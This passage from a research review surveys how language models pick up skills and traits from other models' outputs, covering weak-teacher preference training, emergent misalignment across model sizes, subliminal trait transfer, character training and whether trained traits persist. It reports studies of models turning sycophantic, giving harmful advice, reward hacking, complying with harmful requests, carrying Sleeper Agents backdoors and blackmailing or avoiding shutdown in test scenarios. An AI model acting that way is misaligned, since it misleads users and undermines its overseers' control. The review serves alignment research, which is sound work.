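The overlap measures how closely the difference between the two teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors. Suppose *s* is 0.8, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of 80%, 67% and 56%. The first term is 0.3 × 0.36, or 0.108, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.135. If the errors are independent and there are 10,000 parameters, the overlap will be on the order of 0.01, so the student can learn from two teachers that are both much less accurate than it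 is.

Language models trained on much the same web text probably share many errors, so the independence is harder to count on outside the theorem.

### What else the difference contains

Later work has confirmed the basic result for reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's. Nemotron improved about as much as when it learned from correct and incorrect solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, but SFT on the 7B model's solutions made it worse. Similarly, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered every score, but using DPO to train the model to prefer those answers to Qwen3-0.6B's produced strong gains in mathematics and code.

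It is less clear what the student learns from such pairs. In another test, Lee and colleagues drew both solutions in each pair from one 4B model and varied which were correct. The student's mathematics score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than learning which answer is correct.

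Style is one candidate. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that when the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts which answer is preferred. If a fraction *p* of the larger model's answers and a fraction *q* of the smaller model's have some feature, a guess based on that feature alone is right this often:

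$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p - q|$$

If 80% of the larger model's answers contain a bulleted list and 30% of the smaller model's do, a student can pick the preferred answer 75% of the time by looking for bullets. More data from the same two models does not remove this shortcut, because the difference in formatting remains. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only the formatting could perfectly separate their answers to arithmetic problems.

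They also got much worse results than Geng and colleagues. OLMo2-1B gained 4.8 points from pairs that a judge had selected from many models' answers, but lost 0.1 on average when a single pair of models wrote all the text. The two teams used different students, prompts and writers, so it is unclear why their results differ. The distance between the paired models is an unlikely cause, since widely separated pairs worked well for Geng and colleagues. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students, for example raising Gemma2-2B's gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

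The larger model's answer is also not always the better one. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that when exactly one of two models answered a reasoning question correctly, it was the larger model only about two-thirds of the time. In one case, training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B model's answers over a 3B model's lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

The difference can also include dispositions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 32% of the time after DPO, up from 12% before, although no training example showed this behavior.

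A weak model can also provide contrast without writing any text. In *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model is an earlier version of the student, and training averages the two models' raw scores for each token before comparing them with the correct answer. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the student scores the right one 4 units above the wrong one while the earlier version scores them equally. The student alone gives the wrong token a probability of 1.8%. Averaging with equal weights narrows the gap to 2 units and raises that probability to 12%, so training pushes against the wrong token more than six times as strongly. Students with 3B to 8B parameters scored up to 5.9 points higher in mathematics than with ordinary SFT. The correct answers still came from the dataset, so the earlier version was used only to identify where mistakes were likely.

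### Outplaying the players in the data

A model can also surpass its sources by imitating many of them at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without the board or the rules.

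When they always chose their most probable move, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not outperform the players it was trained on. The advantage disappeared when the models sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, as the theory predicts. A model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players performs at their average, which can't be above the best of them. Always choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the players.

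Suppose each player finds the right move 60% of the time and the majority decides. In the first column below, all mistakes are independent. In the second, every player makes the same mistake in 20% of positions. In the other 80%, each player is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Number of players | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, some shared mistakes |
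|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

Adding players removes the independent mistakes but not the shared ones, so the second column can never rise above 80%. A model trained on millions of games is close to the case in the bottom row.

In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, choosing the most probable move raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from a few positions where a blunder was possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied, and their measurements of common positions support this. They also stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find ideas its sources lacked.

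*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this mechanism skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. The paper studies all three using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and its results again suggest that the variety of the sources matters. The chess models were all the same size, so that experiment does not show whether a larger model would gain more from the same games.

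### When weaker text helps

Text from a weaker model is most useful when another source supplies what that model lacks. Lu and Liu kept the real next token in the training target, and Bansal and colleagues checked solutions against known answers. A filter for correct answers still lets through bad habits and reasoning that reached the right answer by luck, and it can't be used on the many tasks that have no answer to check. Preference pairs can work without such a filter if the better answer is better for reasons that matter, but that is hard to ensure when the two writers have consistently different styles.

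Variety in the training text helps only if it brings in different mistakes. Thirty solutions from one model can be worded differently and still share the same mistakes. Adding text from a second model doesn't always fix this. When Bansal and colleagues split a fixed budget between the 9B and 27B models, two of three students did worse when trained on the mixture than on the 9B model's text alone. The mixture also contained solutions to slightly fewer of the problems.

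Errors that the weaker model shares with the student are the hardest to remove, because neither voting nor comparing similar models will reveal them. A larger student may share fewer of the weaker model's errors, as Burns and colleagues found with labels, but it also has less to learn from the text. Which effect is stronger depends on the gap between the two models, so a larger student does not reliably benefit more from the weaker model's text.

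## How far traits learned from others' outputs spread

A student model can pick up a disposition from text that never shows it, as Blank and colleagues' student did when it became more sycophantic. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. If larger models generalize more from behavior they did not produce, the same narrow examples should change them more broadly. This sometimes happens, but the trend depends on the training data, and the comparison that covers the most datasets shows no trend with model size.

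### Insecure code and reckless advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they elicited interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

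Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from 4B to 671B. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, so that they could subtract the effect of fine-tuning on code at all. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored in each of two runs:

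| Model | Size | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 1.0 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.0 |
| Seven other models | 4B to 120B | No emergent misalignment | No emergent misalignment |

Across all 13 models, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67. That correlation is due to the four models above 200B, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Among the smaller models, one 20B model moved about a point in the other direction.

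When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. However, many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, as does reckless medical advice, so some of the change is the trained behavior itself rather than its spread to other behavior.

### Where the trend is flat

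In 2025, Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models as small as about 0.5B parameters and as large as 32B after training them on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice. Researchers disagree about whether it increases with model size in that range. Dickson's study of models from 1B to 32B found slightly less misalignment in the larger ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

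In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. The tasks were harmless, but the training still produced broader misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the effect was stronger in the larger models and weak or absent in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, so a fourfold difference in size within one family did not produce a clear effect.

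Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models from 4B to 70B on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and help with dangerous requests, on about 3,200 items. For each dataset they removed the test items on the same subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice got no credit for giving more of it. Their score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase:

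$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

If a model deceives in 20% of answers before training and 40% after, the shift is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Here are their results for pairs of models from the same family, next to results by Chua and colleagues (2025) that Schreiber and Goldstein cite:

| Training data and measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
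| Bad medical advice, share of misaligned answers (Chua) | Qwen3-8B: 0 to 9% | Qwen3-32B: about 42% |
| 13 datasets, average shift (Domingues) | Qwen3-8B: 0.24 | Qwen3-32B: 0.20 |
| 13 datasets, average shift (Domingues) | Gemma 3 4B: 0.22 | Gemma 3 12B: 0.22 |

Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code. The same model can therefore look very susceptible or immune depending on the dataset.

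Shifts varied much more between model families than between model sizes. Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.57, compared with 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the LoRA adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

These results do not contradict a threshold near 200B, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model that large. They also trained each model only once per dataset. They counted only coherent answers, and the share of these fell by 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but 13 in Qwen3-32B. As a result, they did not judge the two models on quite the same questions.

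### Size or thoroughness of training

Larger models may become misaligned earlier in training rather than more easily. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 or so updates and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came from update 8 in both runs, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the insecure coding. It came from update 12 or 24 for Qwen3-235B, 28 for Llama-3.1-70B and 32 for Qwen3-30B-Base. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was an exception, because its copy came from update 36 despite the model's size.

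If smaller models take longer to become misaligned, some that showed no effect might have shown one after 100 updates. The same problem arose with reasoning, where Ren and colleagues' smaller students needed more training to recover from an initial drop. Training every model until its misalignment stopped rising would show whether size changes the final level or only how fast models reach it.

How far a trait spreads also seems to depend on how well the model fits the training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example. A larger model usually fits the same data better in the same number of updates, so a comparison by size should also match the models on training loss.

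Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with artificial data in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They pretrained a small model on six invented tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" answer, then taught it the misaligned answer to one task in one domain. The better the model had learned the task beforehand, the more the misaligned answer spread to other domains. Larger models have generally learned more tasks well, so misaligned answers might spread further in them, but the experiment used only six tasks and one model size.

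Askin and colleagues also measured how misalignment spreads in real models with 7B to 14B parameters. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) and misaligned a model on one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, training a model to give bad medical tutoring affected its tutoring in other subjects more than its work on other medical tasks. A test that uses only requests for advice will therefore overstate how broadly the misalignment has spread.

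### When the model writes the text itself

None of these size comparisons includes a model trained on its own misaligned answers, because a well-behaved model seldom writes any. The closest experiment is by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They took 20 harmful requests that their models handled safely and added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each prompt. They had the model answer, then trained it to give the same answer without the remark. The updated model wrote the next answer, and the process repeated.

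All the early answers were safe, yet the models gradually stopped refusing. Qwen3-14B complied with 31% of a separate set of 440 requests before training and 97% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the change. Most of the difference between the original and trained models was indeed in the first few tokens.

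They ran this version on six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The smallest became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 points. Small models had complied more to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. The trend may be flat among the largest models, since compliance rose by 66 points in the 14B model, about as much as in the 32B model, and both ended near the maximum.

The text in this experiment is off-policy because the remark changes what the model writes, but no other model wrote any of it. Larger models can therefore shift more even without training on another model's text. The researchers attribute the larger shift to larger models responding more strongly to whatever is in the prompt. They also tried a fully on-policy version at 14B, in which the model answered without the remark and a copy that saw the remark graded each token. With "Excellent", the two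 14B models ended at 47 to 57% compliance, compared with 94 to 97% in the off-policy version. No other sizes were trained on-policy, so we can't tell how this gap changes as models grow.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up its teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, which is called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often. In their experiments, the trait transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different parameters.

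A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Let *t* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about *Jt*. A training step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *s*, where η is the learning rate:

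$$s = \eta J^\top J t \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert Jt \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its *J* is different. The guarantee also covers only the direction of a small step, not how much of the trait the student will acquire.

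A shared start turns out to be helpful but not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their own controls:

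| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Text from a copy of the student passed on far more of the trait than text from any other model, although all of it would look like random numbers to a reader. In the number-list experiments, Tang and colleagues compared only small models, so their table does not show whether this self-other gap shrinks with model size.

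The gap mostly vanished when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher graded every token. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the other model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. In this setting the 160M Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B, but picked up little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also found that passing on a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities that develop at different points in pretraining. The 160M model may therefore just be a poor student, so this result doesn't establish that larger students learn more from others.

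Much of the preference probably came through the teacher's grades for animal words. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer from the 160M model to the 410M one almost disappeared.

Other work has found subliminal learning to be fragile:

- **Adapter size.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at medium-sized LoRA adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get it with all the weights, in a 160M model, so the title claims too much.
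- **Context.** Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's usual system prompt in place. It named wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.
- **Model family.** The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports almost no change in two Llama-3 students, even though its method could approximately recover the teacher's instructions from the same data.
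- **Complexity.** When the teacher's trait came from a prompt, as in the owl experiment, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a whole claim such as "AI is superior to humans". The paper introduces a more robust setup to overcome both limits.

Even when the effect appears, it may be shallower than a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student that brings up owls may have learned the concept of owls without coming to like them. Most of these experiments therefore study something much simpler than honesty or malice.

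### Who writes and who grades

Misalignment can also pass through harmless-looking text. Askin and colleagues misaligned a teacher model and used it to train a student on only benign prompts. Both had started from the same aligned model. They compared SFT on the teacher's answers, matching the teacher's full probabilities on those answers, and on-policy distillation on the student's own answers. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT and about as much as matching full probabilities on the teacher's answers. For this trait, the detail of the teacher's signal mattered more than which model wrote the answers.

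*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a small study by the AI infrastructure company Baseten of its own training methods, had a different result. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a copy of the same model with a constitution in its prompt (a written list of principles about honesty, safety and helpfulness). Baseten trained the student on safety questions, then tested whether it would object to the false premises in 50 nonsense questions about unrelated subjects.

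When the student wrote the answers and the teacher graded each token, the student objected to more of the nonsense questions and still answered sensible versions of them. When the teacher wrote the answers, the student did no better than before training. Reinforcement learning with a single score per answer did not help either.

The loss function could explain why the studies disagree. Baseten kept the same token-by-token objective when it switched to the teacher's text. Askin et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. trained the student to match the teacher's full probabilities on that text, and both found strong transfer. Piskorz et al. also found that who wrote the text mattered a lot under one kind of loss and hardly at all under another. Because Baseten used one 4B model and 50 questions, its result is better treated as a reason to run the comparison at several model sizes than as evidence about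 the effect of size.

### Training a character on purpose

Companies also give their models a character deliberately, usually without publishing how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open recipe and used it to give 11 personas, from loving to malicious, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona starts from about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The recipe then uses both borrowed text and the student's own:

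1. A larger teacher model answers prompts in character, and the student answers them normally. DPO trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
2. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT then trains it on this text.

To see how far the character had spread, the researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. Training made the models favor the intended traits and avoid opposite ones. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their preferences from 0.44 to 0.87, so the 4B model ended up with much the same character as the two larger ones. The starting model still mattered. Lambert (2025) says in *Opening the black box of character training*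 that Qwen's built-in personality was harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's.

These tests all used chat. In May 2026, a test of the released models checked whether the characters also showed when the models worked as agents that call tools and send emails. It used a classifier that Maiya and colleagues had trained to recognize the persona behind a text, scored by macro-F1, an average over personas that is 1 for perfect recognition and about 0.09 for guessing:

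| Text and stage of training | Score range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, after both stages | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Agents' emails, after the teacher's text only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Agents' emails, after both stages | 0.29 to 0.55 |

Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies and might not detect sarcasm in an email. But most of the drop disappeared when the same models were asked to draft an email without the tools and agent instructions, so the agent setting itself seems to suppress the character. OpenAI's extra training on documents about AI behavior similarly affected tests close to its training but had no effect on agents.

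The second stage helped in all three models, but it also added training, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the student's own text. Training the student on more of the teacher's text instead would separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of using its own text.

A later project covered a wider range of sizes, from 4B to 32B. It used a modified recipe to raise or lower five standard personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Most of the detailed testing was on Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, every adapter changed its target trait more than the other four, but there was some spillover. For instance, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests.

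The control run used a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, yet the trained model apologized for correct answers almost as often as the version trained to be more agreeable. The training procedure evidently changes character by itself, so an experiment on model size would need such a control for every model.

### Examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the effects of narrow training spread at all. In this account, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about what the Assistant is like. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more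 malicious in other situations.

An invented calculation makes the idea concrete. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it is helpful. A malicious assistant would write a given piece of insecure code half the time, and a helpful one 5% of the time, by mistake. By Bayes' rule, each independent example multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

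$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 10 \times \text{old odds}$$

The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user has asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, a malicious Assistant and a non-malicious one would both write it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

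Experiments match the second half of this example quite well. Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, largely prevents broad misalignment even though the training answers are the same. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found a feature inside GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to strengthen something already in the model. Marks and colleagues don't think fine-tuning is literally Bayesian updating, and they are unsure how complete the account is.

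They leave the effect of model size to future work, and the theory could support either direction. A larger model is better at inferring what kind of person would write a text, which should make traits spread further. But it can also represent more specific characters, such as a decent programmer who is careless about security, which should keep the change narrow.

A more definite prediction is that the less obvious the bad intent, the larger a model must be for the trait to spread. A small model may not recognize a subtle vulnerability in code, but it can recognize that advice to ignore chest pain is bad. The evidence fits this fairly well, since bad advice misaligned even very small models, while insecure code did so reliably only in some of the largest. The overlap between medical advice and the test questions could also explain part of this pattern. To distinguish the two explanations,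 researchers could ask each model before training whether the examples look malicious, then check whether the trait spreads only in the models that can tell.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory:

- **Subliminal learning.** If examples are evidence about a character, number lists should mean much the same to any capable reader. Instead, their effect depends heavily on whether teacher and student share their starting parameters, which has nothing to do with character.
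- **Refusals that turned into compliance.** Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models began by training on their own safe answers, which should have been evidence for a cautious Assistant. Once unsafe answers appeared, the theory could explain why they multiplied, but it does not explain how they began.
- **Characters that fade in agents.** A sarcastic Assistant should still be sarcastic when it sends an email. A defender could reply that people also write more soberly at work, or that the model plays a different character there. If every failure to spread counts as a change of character, though, the theory rules out very little.
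- **Aligned models that fell furthest.** Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned beforehand lost more, even after controlling for size. A firmly established helpful character should take more evidence to overturn, although a well-aligned model also has further to fall.

The theory also predicts that training a model on its own bad answer should be as damaging as training it on the same answer from someone else, because the effect depends on what the answer implies about whoever would write it. An aligned model's own text would be safer only because it seldom contains such answers. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on identical bad answers, including some they wrote themselves when instructed to misbehave.

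## Whether such traits last

A trait can spread widely and still be easy to remove. If larger models learn more from other authors' text, what they learn from it might also last longer. The evidence on size is mixed: larger models seem to retain some trained-in behavior more firmly and lose other behavior faster. Very little of this evidence compares traits learned from other authors' text with traits learned from a model's own outputs.

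Researchers test persistence in three ways. They train the model further on unrelated data, such as code. They train it on examples of the opposite behavior. Or they leave its parameters alone and put pressure in the prompt, for instance by telling it to act as a careless doctor. A trait may survive one of these and not another. In each case, a useful measure is how much of the trained model's lead over a control survives:

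$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{lead over the control after the test}}{\text{lead over the control before the test}}$$

Suppose character training raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 80%. Later training on mathematics lowers that score to 75%, and lowers the score of a control model without character training from 60% to 58%. The lead over the control shrinks from 20 points to 17, so retention is 85%. Without the control, retention would appear to be 75% (15 of 20 points), because the mathematics training lowered both models' scores.

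### Two findings about size

The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behavior with SFT, RL and adversarial training. Adversarial training looks for prompts that set off bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. The behavior could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

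In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behavior. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first, but got worse faster and ended up worse. They call this rebound and interpret it as a return to the behavior learned in pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters, the larger ones got worse faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Models with more pretraining showed the same pattern in a comparison of TinyLlama versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

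They explain rebound with a theory of data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as compressing all the datasets together. When a small new dataset arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

$$\frac{\text{damage to the alignment data}}{\text{damage to the pretraining data}} \sim \frac{\text{size of the pretraining data}}{\text{size of the alignment data}}$$

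If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as alignment training did, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. The theorem describes a model that learned everything at once, but real models learn in sequence, with the alignment data near the end. The ratio also doesn't include model size, so only the experiments support the claim about size.

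Another possible explanation for those experiments is that larger models learn faster from whatever they are shown, including a few hundred bad examples, without being pulled back towards anything. Researchers could test this by training models towards a behavior that neither pretraining nor alignment had taught. If larger models adopted it just as quickly, the earlier results could be explained without a pull.

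Ji and colleagues also ran a test without bad examples. They saved copies of a model at three points during SFT, then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs always gave a lower training loss, which they take as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. The difference in loss, averaged over nine comparisons, did not grow with model size. It was 0.024 for Llama2-7B and 0.022 for Llama2-13B. The loss also depends on how predictable each copy's text is, so it measures resistance only indirectly.

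### How both findings could hold

The two results may be compatible if size strengthens whatever a model has learned most deeply, regardless of who wrote it. For Ji and colleagues' models that was pretraining, and the few thousand good examples added little by comparison. For Hubinger and colleagues' models it may have been the conditional behavior, which the researchers deliberately trained in before the safety training began. But this explanation would fit any result unless "deeply" is defined independently of what survives.

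Another explanation is that the outcome depends on how much the later training overlaps with the trait. Ordinary safety training seldom contains the cue, so little of it directly counters the conditional behavior, while Ji and colleagues' bad examples directly countered the good behavior. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary text interfered less with a rare task in a larger model. Larger models might therefore keep a trait better through unrelated training but lose it faster when trained against it. Adversarial training fits this explanation less well because its prompts are meant to trigger the bad behavior, though they may not contain the real cue.

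There is little direct evidence on how forgetting varies with model size. Huang and colleagues' wider models forgot rare tasks less, which supports the idea of overlap, but the tasks were artificial. The damage from off-model SFT showed no trend with size and was usually easy to undo, so a skill or trait that seems lost may only be suppressed. Studies of forgetting should measure how quickly a skill or trait recovers as well as how much it declines.

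### Text about AI placed early in training

If depth is what matters, a developer might put examples of good behavior in pretraining instead of adding them at the end of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9B parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they added documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and behave well. Other language models wrote all of these stories, articles and papers, so the experiment tests the effect of text that the trained model did not write.

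The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model without the added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. After both models went through the same SFT and preference training, the rates were 34% and 9%, respectively. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained, though the prompts in the two tests differed.

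The effect of documents about badly behaved AI did not last in the same way. The documents raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after post-training the model chose badly less often than the one trained without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

Adding good documents only late in pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Models given half a billion tokens of these documents in the last 1% of pretraining made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models given about ten times as many tokens spread throughout. This small difference is hard to explain if persistence depends mainly on the amount of data.

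The good behavior survived unrelated training. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and their rates of bad choices hardly changed. They found no sign of the rebound that Ji and colleagues had predicted. But all the models, including the one trained on the good documents, developed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

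OpenAI trained models about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of these documents, then gave them reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions, but no safety training. The harm from the documents about bad AI tended to disappear. On most chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI ended up with similar scores, and neither did worse than a model trained without the extra documents. OpenAI's models differed from Tice and colleagues' in both size and later training, so we can't attribute the weaker effect to size.

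Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution, the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that these documents, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL. That RL also rewarded harmless behavior, so the result shows that the benefits survived training in the same direction, but it is little evidence about unrelated or opposed training. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended behavior and then on 1,250 to 80,000 alignment examples. The documents reduced misalignment at every amount of later training.

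### A few examples against a trained-in motive

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of different sizes on up to a billion tokens of documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, then on 8,192 example decisions that went against that motive.

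In one version, both motives led to the same decision in every example. In another, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with decisions that only the opposite motive would explain. They then tested a 110B model on cases where the motives conflict:

| Motive in the documents | Follows it after examples that fit both motives | Follows it after 2% of the examples favor the other motive |
|---|---|---|
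| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

The 12B and 27B models were similarly sensitive. A 4B model had not picked up either motive from the documents at any dose tried. Larger size therefore seems to have helped models acquire the motive, but it did not obviously help them keep it. Most conditions had only one run, and the 110B model came from a different family, so a moderate effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

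Under the persona selection model, the 98% of examples that fit both motives equally well provide no evidence about the dispatcher's character. All the evidence came from the other 164 examples, and it all pointed the same way, so they matter more than their 2% share suggests.

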